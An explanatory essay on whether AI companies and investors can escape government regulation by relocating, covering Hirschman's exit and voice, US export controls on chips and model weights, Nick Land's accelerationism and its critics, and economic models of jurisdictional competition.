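# Can capital escape political control of AI development?

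## What does it mean for capital to leave, and what would have to move?

Capital mobility is the ability of owners to move their wealth between jurisdictions. It has long been part of arguments about taxation and labour law, and is now part of arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers argue that governments cannot constrain the development of advanced AI because the companies that build it and the investors who fund it can move away, route their work around the rules, or get the rules changed by threatening to leave. A stronger version of the argument treats markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process, "technocapital", which no political authority can stop or steer for long. Its best-known advocate is the British philosopher Nick Land, who treats "exit" almost as a political programme. Social scientists use "exit" in an older and narrower sense.

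### Exit and voice

The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the word "exit" that sense in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice, or they can leave, which he called exit. A parent who thinks the local school teaches mathematics badly can use voice by going to the head teacher, organising other parents or standing for the school board, or she can exit by moving her child to another school.

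Each option changes the value of the other. If the school loses money with every pupil who goes, the head teacher has more reason to listen to a parent who could plausibly leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens the parent's voice. But if the other school is easy to get into, the parents who care most about mathematics may leave first without complaining. Exit then replaces voice, because nobody who remains presses for better teaching. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, saw this second effect in nineteenth-century Europe, where many people who might otherwise have become socialists or reformers at home emigrated. He cites a study of Italy before the First World War in which emigration and the socialist vote moved in opposite directions.

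The same essay applies the pair to wealth. Adam Smith observed that a landowner belongs to the country where his estate lies, while the owner of "stock" (money and business assets) can move it to a country with lighter taxes. Montesquieu welcomed this because a merchant who could send his fortune abroad on a slip of paper was hard to plunder, so rulers had to govern better. Hirschman was more concerned about the twentieth century, when owners often moved their capital, or threatened to, if a government planned to tax privilege or spread the gains of growth more evenly. This made reform harder and sometimes effectively blocked it.

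Hirschman qualified his argument by adding that owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries feel they have nowhere else to go, so they try to shape public opinion and policy instead. He based this on a deliberately simple model, which he admitted dealt poorly with a group of small countries. The qualification still matters for AI because the United States is large and powerful, and the leading frontier AI companies (firms that train models at or near the most capable level of their time) have their headquarters there.

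### What would have to move

An AI company depends on both land and stock, so it does not fit neatly into Smith's contrast between them. The table lists six things people may mean by AI capital leaving. The speeds are order-of-magnitude estimates that assume nobody obstructs the move.

| What would move | How fast | Which government holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Seconds for a bank transfer | The state that regulates the bank; for most global banks, the United States as well |
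| Legal domicile | Months | The state of registration, and any state whose rules depend on where the parent company sits |
| Chips and data centres | Weeks to ship chips; years to replace a data centre | The state where the building stands, the operator's home state, and the United States where its export rules cover the chips |
| Staff | Days for one person; many months for a whole laboratory | The state where they live and work |
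| Model weights | Hours to copy | The state where the developer and its servers are |
| Customers | They stay where they are; a seller can cut them off in hours | The state where they live, and the seller's home state |

Money can move quickly, but it isn't always free to leave. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists what a company would have to take abroad to escape American leverage: chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Under a US statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an unusual threat from abroad and then, without a vote in Congress, freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. Any international bank that wants to keep its American business would then have to refuse the company as a client. The essay relies on statutes and precedents from other industries because there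 was no attempted departure by a frontier AI company to study.

A company can change its legal domicile, the country in which it is registered, by filing paperwork, and little else moves with it. Registering elsewhere may not free the company from restrictions, either. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US restrictions on advanced chips apply to any company that has its headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does. They therefore still cover a subsidiary that a Chinese developer registers in Singapore.

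Data centres are the part of the industry most like Smith's land. Compute (the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models) needs electricity, cooling and fast network links, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that these needs mean sites are not interchangeable. The chips themselves are easy to transport, but under US rules a company that ships its own controlled chips abroad is exporting them, even if it doesn't sell them, so the government can refuse permission.

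More than one government may have a claim on the same data centre. The host state has a claim because the building is on its territory, and the state where the operating company has its headquarters has one because international law recognises some authority over a state's own nationals abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value. These figures are approximate because investment stands in for computing capacity, Chinese projects are probably undercounted, and no operator could be identified for 36% of the value. The paper also warns that whether a legal claim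 gives a government control depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. Still, a developer that moved its work from Virginia to an American-run data centre in Europe would remain subject to a claim by the United States and become subject to one by the host state.

Staff and model weights are much easier to move. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves, and someone can copy the file that holds them in an afternoon. Redwood Research doubts that what departing staff know would be enough to compete with the company they left. It expects that a copy of the weights would be detected, because a highly capable model would appear with no large training run behind it. These are forecasts, but a case from 2026 gives some idea of the law's hold on staff and weights.

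On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as outside it, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Hendrix (2026). Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert 2026). Its withdrawal letter mentions "deemed export", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner who is already in the country (quoted in Cyber Security News 2026). Giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to such technology can therefore count as an export.

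The episode is strong evidence that a government can cut off a company's customers and part of its staff within a day. It is weaker evidence that a government can keep weights from leaving, since Anthropic obeyed and nobody tried to carry a copy abroad. Standing American law on weights has also weakened. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 specifically controlled the export of weights. The next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and a new regulation removed the control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

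Customers are the only item in the table that a company can't take with it. A developer that relocates but keeps selling to Americans or Europeans is still subject to American or European law on those sales. It can comply with that law, evade it, or withdraw from the market, which are the choices companies have in Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's model of AI regulation as a game between companies and governments.

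### Whose rules a company escapes

Three legal terms recur in this debate. An export control requires government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons; the June order to Anthropic was one. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a more lenient rule or jurisdiction. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. An extraterritorial rule binds conduct abroad because of some link, such as sales, components, nationality or currency. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under an American rule of November 2026, the owner of a foreign data centre may need US permission to keep using chips it has already installed if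 it starts to rent large amounts of their capacity to Chinese-owned companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, presented the November rule, a response to the rentals, as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia escapes a control imposed by a foreign government, that of the United States. Its owners, offices and most of its staff can stay in China, under Chinese law, and Chinese officials may be pleased with the arrangement. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic faced its own government, which could reach its headquarters, employees and bank accounts.

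A leaky chip embargo is therefore poor evidence that states have lost control of domestic companies. The American government could fail completely to keep its chips from Chinese developers while the Chinese government still controlled every one of those developers. Likewise, Anthropic's quick compliance with an order from Washington is weak evidence that Washington can deny computing power to a company in Shenzhen, which has its own government's support and strong reasons to evade the restrictions.

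### Four claims that people run together

"Capital will escape regulation" can mean that firms leave, that they win by threatening to leave, that they win by lobbying, or that states deregulate because they compete with each other. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) separates these in its catalogue of the ways AI companies and states strengthen or weaken one another. It lists relocation, the threat of relocation and lobbying as separate corporate tactics, and favourable regulation as one of the ways states build up their own firms. The catalogue does not measure how often any of these works, but its distinctions are useful because each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

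Evidence that firms leave must include assets, people or registrations that crossed a border, and some reason to think that a rule drove them out rather than, say, the price of electricity. It also matters what the firms left. Google gave up its Chinese service rather than comply with censorship law, one of the cases Lancieri and colleagues mention. It lost a market but remained a Californian company under American jurisdiction.

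A count of relocations cannot measure how well threats to relocate work, because a successful threat produces no departure. If no companies leave, they may be stuck, or legislators may have given in before any company moved. Redwood Research concludes that AI companies that cannot leave the United States cannot use relocation as a bargaining chip either. That seems too quick, because legislators may believe a bluff, and a company that cannot leave the country can still leave California for Texas or hold a product back from Europe. Business may even have influence when nobody threatens anything, because governments need its investment. Political scientists call this structural power.

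Lobbying is what Hirschman calls voice, and it does not require the ability to leave. On his account, we should expect capital that has nowhere to go to lobby, so a large lobbying operation in Washington may be a sign that capital cannot leave. Lobbying also differs from exit in its political meaning, because a government that drops a bill after lobbyists persuade its members had the power to pass it.

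Competition between states can lead a government to weaken its rules without any company asking, either to attract foreign investment or to stay ahead of a rival power. This is hard to distinguish from the effect of lobbying, as Executive Order 14179 shows. President Trump issued the order in January 2025, rescinding several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues read it as bringing American policy closer to the commercial interests of the American AI industry, and also as a signal meant to draw AI investment to the United States, perhaps including companies that would move there for the lighter rules. Both readings are plausible, and choosing between them would require evidence that isn't in the order's text, such as who asked officials for what and how much those officials worried about China or Europe. Either reading could be right even if no American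 developer had left the country or was able to.

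## Why do some writers hold that capital cannot be governed?

A government that loosens its rules to attract investment has still made a decision, and its successor can reverse it. Nick Land thinks such reversals make little difference in the long run, because governments can at most slow technocapital for a while. This claim, the inevitability thesis, began on the fringe of British academic philosophy. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* describes how technology billionaires and far-right thinkers later took up Land's ideas.

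### Land's texts

Land gave "Meltdown" as a talk at the Virtual Futures conference in spring 1994, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The text mixes philosophy with science fiction and tells a story instead of setting out its argument in order. *Meltdown* begins in the Renaissance, when ocean navigation and the spread of buying and selling started to speed each other up. In Land's account, the result is a "technocapital singularity", a point at which markets and machines change too fast for any society to absorb. Politics "tries to get a grip" and fails. Land lists the powers that he thinks commerce has already destroyed: the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's blockade of British trade, the German Reich (twice), and the Soviet bloc.

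Land argues that neither investors nor governments control capital, so his claim is not that rich people escape governments. He says investors profit from capital only as long as they obey its one rule, which is to maximise profit. In his account, the owners of capital lost control of it in the late nineteenth century. Fascist and social-democratic states then tried to take control, and their efforts fell into crisis in the 1980s.

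*Meltdown* even gives a timetable of thresholds on the way to the singularity: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before. If the halving continued forever, the gaps would total 512 years, so the series would end in 2012. Land attaches no events to the dates where he lists them, and they look more like the product of arithmetic than of historical research.

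Twenty years later he gave the idea an economic basis in *Teleoplexy*, a 2014 essay published by Urbanomic. He starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that people often produce more by roundabout methods. Someone who spends a week making a net, and eats less that week, will afterwards catch more fish than someone who keeps fishing by hand. The decision to make the net is both economic, because it requires saving, and technological, because it produces a tool. Land concludes that technology and economics are barely distinct under capitalism, and he calls their joint movement "techonomic". He uses "teleoplexy" to mean a self-reinforcing "cybernetic intensification", a phrase that Neon Vagabond quotes.

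Nick Land's favourite example is Bitcoin. In a passage from his later work *Crypto-Current*, quoted in 421's *Nick Land*, he points out that people who exploit the currency's financial rewards automatically strengthen its technical operation. This happens because the network pays new coins to those whose computers secure it.

The clearest statement of this view is Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). Accelerationism holds that we should push capitalism's development further instead of resisting it. Land's argument rests on the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker and the sound gets louder with each pass through the amplifier. Land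 thinks that commerce and industry amplify each other in this second way, in a process that has no purpose beyond its own growth and for which mankind is a "temporary host, not its master".

Land also thinks that the time available for making decisions is shrinking, because events come faster while deliberation takes as long as ever. People assume that they will always have about as long as they have now. He suspects that if the public is starting to debate acceleration, "it's just in time to be too late".

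Land's best-known line on this subject, "Capital is nothing but pure exit", comes from a podcast interview, according to Lake (2019) in *On ‘exit’ from capital*. Asked how people might exit from capitalism, Land answered that they can't, because capital is itself a movement of escape and turns every serious attempt to leave it into material for more growth. Hirschman's parent who changes schools leaves one organisation for another, but Land's "exit" involves no particular person or place, so the line is not evidence that an AI company can leave the United States. Land comes closer to that question in more recent writing, where he describes capital as freeing itself from ethnic and geographical ties and from the guardianship of political institutions, as Tuomas (2022) reports in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, an article in the Lithuanian philosophy journal *Problemos*.

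It may not be fair to treat texts that Land wrote over more than twenty years as one argument. Pelotas Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, notes that Land now distances himself from much of what he wrote before the mid-2000s, as if it came from another life. Tuomas, however, finds the same account of capital in Land's work from the early 1990s to 2018, with a more authoritarian politics added later. The texts do seem to agree at least on whether politics can restrain capital.

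### The argument in steps

Put in order, the thesis runs as follows:

1. Markets and technology reinforce each other, so both change faster and faster.
2. Political institutions need more time to decide than markets and technology need to change.
3. Capital goes where it is least constrained.
4. A polity that constrains capital loses wealth and power to polities that do not.
5. So no constraint on capital lasts.

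The numbering is a reconstruction, but the ideas are Land's. In the 2017 essay, he explicitly states that commerce and industry feed each other and that institutions are too slow. *Meltdown* describes "hyper-fluid" capital that takes away the advantages rich countries owed to their location. It also claims that "hot" cultures, which innovate, always destroy "cold" ones, which do not.

These premises are not enough to support the conclusion. Slow politics makes rules arrive late, but a late rule can stay in force for a century. For every rule to fail, some less constrained place must always be able to host the activity. The polity with the rule must also lose so much, and so soon, that it gives in or collapses. And governments must be unable to agree on a common rule. These conditions are empirical and may hold for one industry but not another. Formal models of competition for capital are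 attempts to identify when they hold.

### What later writers kept

A writer who says that AI cannot be stopped may be predicting that the technology will arrive whatever governments do. She may instead be claiming that if a country restrains AI, it will fall behind those that don't. Or she may be endorsing AI's advance and asking people to help it along. Evidence for one of these positions is not evidence for the others. A country could fall behind and still keep its rules because its voters prefer them, and a writer's support for an outcome is no reason to expect it.

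Land endorses what he predicts, though in a peculiar way. He says the point of analysing capitalism is to do more of it, but he offers people nothing in return. Kritik Bakış summarises his view as being that digital superintelligence will kill everyone. Tuomas, who sees capital's separation from human beings as a problem, says that for Land the problem is that it has not yet gone far enough.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen adopted Land's vocabulary in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine". He kept the idea that markets and technology feed each other but dropped Land's indifference to people, insisting that the machine works for us. He also dropped Land's view that the process is inevitable. In a passage that Kritik Bakış quotes, he calls for deliberate effort to keep the "techno-capital upward spiral" going, which implies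 that it could stop. He names bureaucracy and the precautionary principle among his enemies, which would be odd if he thought that no constraint could hold. His manifesto is best read as a case for deregulation by someone who believes that regulation can constrain capital.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted at the time under the name Beff Jezos. Its early statements say both that technocapital cannot be stopped and that people ought to speed it up. They also argue from thermodynamics that life and markets spread because they are good at capturing and using energy. Wanting to hasten something inevitable is not strictly contradictory, since its date may not be fixed. But if effort can bring the date forward, opposing effort can presumably push it back, and a delay of several decades would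 satisfy many people who want AI regulated.

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, made the most sober version of the prediction, without Land's metaphysics, in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025). The essay compares humanity to a stream flowing into existing valleys rather than a captain choosing a course. As evidence, it notes that different people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, and that isolated societies have developed similar technologies. Mechanize concludes that the full automation of work will come, and that the only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for someone else to do it.

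This is good evidence that suppressing an invention in one laboratory won't suppress it everywhere, but much weaker evidence that governments can't regulate an invention once it exists. Several engineers independently built motor cars in the 1880s, yet governments almost everywhere went on to license drivers and inspect brakes.

| Writer | Predicts that constraint will fail? | Conditional claim | Endorses the process? |
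|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, and in 1994 he gave dates | Innovative cultures destroy those that hold out | Yes, without expecting people to benefit |
| Andreessen | No; he urges people to keep the spiral going | A society that slows technology stagnates | Yes, as a benefit to people |
| Effective accelerationists | Yes | Whatever uses energy best will spread | Yes |
| Mechanize | Yes for the destination, less so for the timing | Those who abstain leave the work to others | Yes |

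### Is politics always too slow?

Self-reinforcing growth is common, and it generally ends. The howl from a loudspeaker, for example, stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power. Land himself says that his thresholds follow a "logistic curve", an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens out, although his halving intervals do not fit that pattern. Tuomas suggests that growth might flatten because it damages the climate, which could halt acceleration before any singularity arrives, or because capital still circulates through the work of people who can go on strike. Whether automation could remove that dependence on labour is a separate question.

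Land's argument about speed is stronger. A rule that describes a technology in detail can be out of date before officials publish it, and people will look for gaps in it. The Chinese companies that rented chips in Southeast Asia found such a gap.

But courts can apply much existing law, such as the rules on fraud, negligence and theft, to products that nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it. Executive branches can also act much faster than parliaments, as the US Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Some parts of the AI industry also change slowly. A developer may release several models in the years it takes to replace a data centre, so governments have more time to regulate data centres than models.

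### Does capital need a state?

The premise that capital goes where it is least constrained treats markets as separate from governments, a view the economic historian Karl Polanyi rejected in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that Parliament deliberately created the free market of nineteenth-century Britain. The Poor Law reform of 1834, for example, withdrew the local relief that had kept many labourers out of the labour market, so they had to look for wages. Keeping such markets open then required more administrators and more inspection. Resistance to these markets was largely unplanned. People who had lost their protection against hunger or unemployment demanded new protection, and governments of very different parties supplied it.

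If he is right, half of Land's feedback loop already contains a government. Land's own work offers some support for this. *Meltdown* admires China's Special Economic Zones as places where control from above was dissolving, but the Chinese government created those zones and set their boundaries. And in *The Thirst for Annihilation*, his early book on the French writer Georges Bataille, Land wrote that capitalism had never existed "as an achieved system", because political intervention had always restrained competition. Lyddon quotes the passage in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*. It is awkward for Land's view that no restraint lasts, because it implies that capitalism has always been under some restraint.

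Polanyi's history shows that states created markets, but it doesn't prove that states can control them now. Land could reply that the process needed governments at first but no longer does.

In *The Code of Capital* (2019), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor gives a reason to think that capital has not outgrown the state. She argues that an asset becomes capital only when the law gives its holder certain advantages. The holder's claim comes before the claims of others (priority), it lasts over time (durability), it binds strangers as well as the people who signed the contract (universality), and the holder can turn it into money when necessary (convertibility). Lawyers obtain these advantages by combining a few old devices, such as property, collateral, trusts, companies and bankruptcy. Each device works because a court will ultimately order somebody to pay or to hand something over, and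 officials will enforce the order.

An AI company depends on many legal claims that a state enforces. Model weights are worth billions partly because an employee who sells a copy may go to prison. Lenders finance data centres because they can seize the buildings and chips if the borrower defaults. Shareholders rely on the law to protect their stake in a company whose machines they have never seen. A country without constraints would be useless to these people. They want a country that leaves them alone but constrains everyone else on their behalf, which is much harder to find than one without a government.

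Lake reports a Marxist objection that reaches a similar conclusion, which is that accelerationists treat capital as a machine when it is a social relation. Owning something means having a claim against other people, and somebody has to uphold that claim.

Tuomas regards Bitcoin as Land's most solid case for the independence of capital. The network records who holds which coins, and a transfer needs no bank or judge. This works because a bitcoin is only an entry in that record. A data centre, by contrast, is a building, and a ledger that names its owner cannot remove trespassers. Tuomas also points out that even Bitcoin has a physical side, because the computers that maintain it use a great deal of electricity.

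### Several states may be enough

Land could accept nearly all of this and still have a strong reply, which is that capital needs a state but not any particular one. If several governments are willing to enforce property rights, and each would rather host an industry than let a rival host it, investors can play them off against one another. Each government may then govern the capital on its own territory while no one governs capital as a whole.

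Pistor's own evidence supports his argument. She shows that lawyers write a large share of the world's financial contracts under English or New York State law. Courts in many other countries respect that choice, so the owner of an asset can often change which law protects it without moving anything, but still needs some law to protect it.

The reply also fits Land's later writing. In *Crypto-Current* he describes capital as "essentially capitals, at war", a phrase that 421 quotes. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* notes his sympathy for secession and the break-up of large states, which would increase the number of landlords.

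This revision answers Polanyi and Pistor but weakens the thesis, which now depends on how many states could host the activity and how they behave, rather than on the nature of capital. Any of a hundred countries can register a shell company, but very few could supply the chips, electricity, staff and finance that a frontier AI company needs, and the United States has legal leverage over several of these even abroad. An agreement between two or three governments might therefore close most of the market. They might never reach one, but the obstacle would then be their rivalry rather than capital's ability to escape.

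A state that wins the competition for developers also keeps its power to regulate them. It can attract a developer with light rules, then tighten them after the developer has spent billions on buildings it can't move. Rival states also don't always compete by relaxing their controls on business. Land counts the Third Reich among the powers that commerce destroyed, but the countries that defeated it were the Soviet Union, which had abolished most private enterprise, and Britain and the United States, which had imposed rationing and price controls for the war. Germany controlled its economy too, so the war was not a case of a less constrained economy winning. Whether rivalry between states rules out restraint in other cases has to be settled from the historical record.

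### Did the winner have to win?

Several philosophers object to the form of Land's argument more than to its premises. e-flux quotes his statement that capitalism "has no external limit" and describes how he treats politics and morality as mere blockages to it. Tuomas reports that Noys, who gave accelerationism its name, called the position "Deleuzian Thatcherism". Land took much of his vocabulary from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and shared Margaret Thatcher's policy of deregulation. Tuomas adds that Land formed his views around the collapse of the Soviet Union, when capitalism seemed to be beyond political control, and on this reading he mistook an impression from that decade for a law of history.

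Tuomas's main complaint is that Land allows the process only one direction. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism rebuilds boundaries as it removes them. Land keeps only the removal, so he has little to say about why strict state borders have become important again. Land also says that capital follows its own course, beyond human understanding. If so, it is hard to see how he can know where it is going. It might just as well slow itself down or lead nowhere.

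Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher who once worked with ideas close to Land's, makes the sharpest version of the charge in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). Land describes history as a process of selection, and Negarestani answers that being selected differs from being selected *for*. If the most successful AI companies all turned out to be in lightly regulated places, the light regulation might explain their success, or it might only have accompanied the actual causes, such as rich investors, good universities and a large home market. To know which, one has to identify the mechanism that did the selecting and what would have happened otherwise. Without that, Negarestani says, Land has only redescribed what happened as what had to happen. Even a correct explanation of why something won would not show that it deserved to win.

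Land's definition of capital makes the problem worse. In the 2017 essay he says that anything able to feed acceleration consistently must, by its essence, be capital. If a government nationalised its AI laboratories and then overtook every private competitor, most people would call that a victory of the state over capital. By Land's definition the state would have become capital, so the thesis would survive, but it could no longer be used to predict what will happen.

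The 1994 timetable could be checked against events, and it failed, as Tuomas says. He also says that the idea of a singularity has faded, but he was writing in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the idea has since come back. Land's later texts give no comparable dates, so it is harder to say what would count against the thesis. In Non.copyriot's paraphrase, *Teleoplexy* names things that could obstruct the process, including states, their intelligence agencies and large corporations, and then says that the process must prevail because capitalism's only alternative is to perish. But perishing is still an alternative, and if obstruction could cause that, the outcome was never certain.

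A version of the claim worth testing has to define capital in the ordinary way and set a deadline by which political constraint must fail. For AI, it might say that a country that imposes a costly rule on its frontier developers will, within ten years, lose the developers, lose its lead to a less regulated rival, or give up the rule. A country that kept such a rule for ten years and stayed in the lead would refute the claim. A repeal would support it if lawmakers acted because developers had left or because they believed developers were about to leave. A repeal that followed a change of government or a successful lobbying campaign would count only if lawmakers acted out of fear of losing the industry.

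## When does the mobility of capital make governments weaken their rules?

Lawmakers have good reason to fear losing an industry only if its firms would gain by leaving. Whether they would gain depends on how the rule is drafted, what the firms earn where they are, and which other places could take them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly as it applies to taxes and pollution.

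### One firm's choice

Suppose a developer would earn profit Ph at home, before paying to comply with a new rule, and Pf doing the same work abroad. Complying costs C and moving costs M. Moving avoids a fraction a of the compliance cost, where a is between 0 and 1. All amounts cover the same period, say ten years.

If the firm stays, it keeps Ph − C. If it leaves, it keeps Pf − (1 − a)C − M, because it still pays the part of C that it can't avoid. Leaving is therefore better only if

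aC > (Ph − Pf) + M

In words, the compliance cost that the firm avoids has to exceed the profit it gives up plus the cost of moving.

In an invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars, Ph = 10, Pf = 8 and M = 3, so the right-hand side is 5. If the law covers only work done inside the country, then a = 1 and the firm gains by leaving once compliance costs more than 5. If the law follows sales, so that moving avoids only a fifth of the cost, then a = 0.2 and C would have to exceed 25. But at a compliance cost of 10 the firm already earns nothing at home, and moving would leave it with a loss of 3. It would close the business or stop selling in the country before it relocated.

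Legislators largely determine how far a company can escape a law by moving when they decide what the law applies to. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Google Books in *AI regulation*. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the "fair use" defence protected it, and then offered the service to readers in Europe. European copyright law covered only copying done in Europe, so it did not apply to the scanning. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, can apply to a provider anywhere if its system affects the European market. But it is unclear whether European copyright law covers training that takes place elsewhere. Moving may therefore free a company from one duty but not from another.

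M is small for anything that a company hasn't built yet. With M = 0 and a = 1, the threshold in the example falls from 5 to 2. A rule may therefore divert new data centres to other countries without driving out any existing ones, and a count of departures would miss this effect. A foreign government can also lower the threshold with subsidies, which raise Pf or pay part of M.

### Why governments might undercut one another

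Competition between governments isn't always harmful. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that it could work much like a market. If a city is surrounded by many towns, each with its own combination of taxes and services, a family that wants good schools can pay higher taxes to live in a town that has them, while a couple without children can choose one with lower taxes. Their moves show what they are willing to pay for, and a town that wastes money loses residents.

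Nechyba (2007), in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, counts seven conditions in Tiebout's article. For example, people must be able to move freely and know what each town offers, there must be many towns, and a town's services must not affect its neighbours. Stiglitz, in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (1982), calls the assumptions that make such competition efficient "fairly restrictive".

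The effects of competition among governments also depend on the kind of tax they use. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, modelled towns whose households differ and can move. Competition among the towns could be efficient if they charged a head tax, a fixed sum per resident. When they used property taxes instead, inefficiencies eliminated most of the potential gain.

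Tiebout's movers were households. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, asked what happens when capital moves and local governments tax it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A country has many identical jurisdictions and a fixed total stock of capital. Owners put their capital wherever it earns most after tax, so it earns the same net return everywhere.
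2. One small jurisdiction slightly raises its tax on each unit of capital. It is too small to affect the net return, so capital owners as a group don't bear the tax. Local landowners bear it, because their rents fall. For every $1 that the increase would raise if no capital left, residents lose $1 of private income.
3. Some capital does leave. Let e be the elasticity of capital to the tax, meaning the percentage change in local capital when the tax rises by 1%. It is negative. The government collects only 1 + e dollars for each dollar that residents lose.
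4. The government goes on raising the tax until the extra services are worth exactly what residents give up for them. If v is the value to residents of the last dollar of services, it stops where v × (1 + e) = 1, or v = 1/(1 + e).

If e = −0.2, then v = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Residents get only 80 cents of services for each dollar of private income they give up, so they accept the exchange only while each dollar of services is worth at least $1.25 to them. They therefore don't build a flood wall worth $1.20 for every dollar it costs.

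Yet the jurisdictions could afford the wall if they all raised the tax by the same amount. Capital would then have nowhere better to go, and its owners would pay the whole increase out of their net return. In the model's equilibrium no capital moves, because the jurisdictions are identical and make the same choice. Mobility still weakens policy, because every government expects capital to leave if it alone raises the tax, and so spends too little.

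The governments in the model would prefer a head tax, and if they could charge a high enough one, they would stop taxing capital and fund services fully. Zodrow and Mieszkowski simply assume that they can't, which is a weakness of the model. Wildasin and Wilson, in *Theoretical Issues in Local Public Economics*, note the criticism that the model doesn't explain why governments tax mobile capital in the first place. Real governments have other taxes, though voters may object to them.

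### A safety rule is not a tax

A safety rule raises no money, and this changes the result. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab worked through the case of pollution standards in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988). If a small jurisdiction doesn't tax capital but requires firms to spend money on keeping the air clean, some capital leaves. Residents lose nothing on the last unit to leave, since it was earning just enough to pay its owners and cover its own compliance costs. But they do bear the cost of compliance on the capital that stays, which comes out of local incomes. That is the true cost of cleaner air, so a government that acts for its residents will weigh it against the benefit and choose the right standard.

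Now suppose the jurisdiction also taxes capital. It then loses tax revenue with each unit that leaves, which gives the government a reason to relax the standard. In this model, mobility weakens safety rules only when a government gets some extra benefit from having the capital there. From an AI company, that benefit could be tax revenue, well-paid jobs that people couldn't find elsewhere, or military advantage.

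Oates and Schwab also assume that pollution stays where firms produce it, but many AI risks cross borders. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital's computers from another continent. If a developer moves abroad and its model remains available to such people, the country it left loses the revenue but still faces the risk, which makes a strict rule less attractive. Even if the developer can't move, a government might choose a weak rule because much of the benefit of a safety rule goes to foreigners, who can't vote there.

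The effect of mobility also depends on the number of possible hosts. Zodrow and Mieszkowski's jurisdictions are small, so capital that leaves one spreads thinly across the rest. If there were only two identical jurisdictions, capital leaving one would lower the return in the other, so only half as much would leave. Reworking their algebra for this case changes an elasticity of −0.2 to −0.1 and lowers v from 1.25 to about 1.11. With a single jurisdiction, e is zero and mobility has no effect.

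In practice, places differ, which may favour the leading one. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman argued in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonisation* (2004) that a region where an industry has clustered can charge higher taxes than its rivals. Firms earn more by being near one another, and the region can tax part of that advantage without making them want to leave. In the inequality above, the advantage is Ph − Pf. But a cluster can also make a government nervous. In an industry with only four or five leading firms, capital leaves a whole firm at a time, and one departure could be a serious loss.

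### Regulation as a game

These models leave out what a government can do after a firm has moved. Lancieri and colleagues add this in their account of AI regulation as a three-step game.

A government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. It usually starts there because it already has inspectors, courts and police, and enforcing a law abroad is expensive. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule. In this account, evading means moving the regulated activity elsewhere while still supplying customers in the original country. If companies evade the rule, the government either tolerates it or enforces the rule more widely, for instance by applying it to conduct abroad.

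Within one country, the game can end with no regulation, compliance, some companies complying while others evade, or companies leaving the market. Evasion is hard for a company that needs large, visible assets. For example, officials can seize a shipment of cars at the port. Evasion is much easier for an online casino, which can serve gamblers in a country where its business is illegal. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to react.

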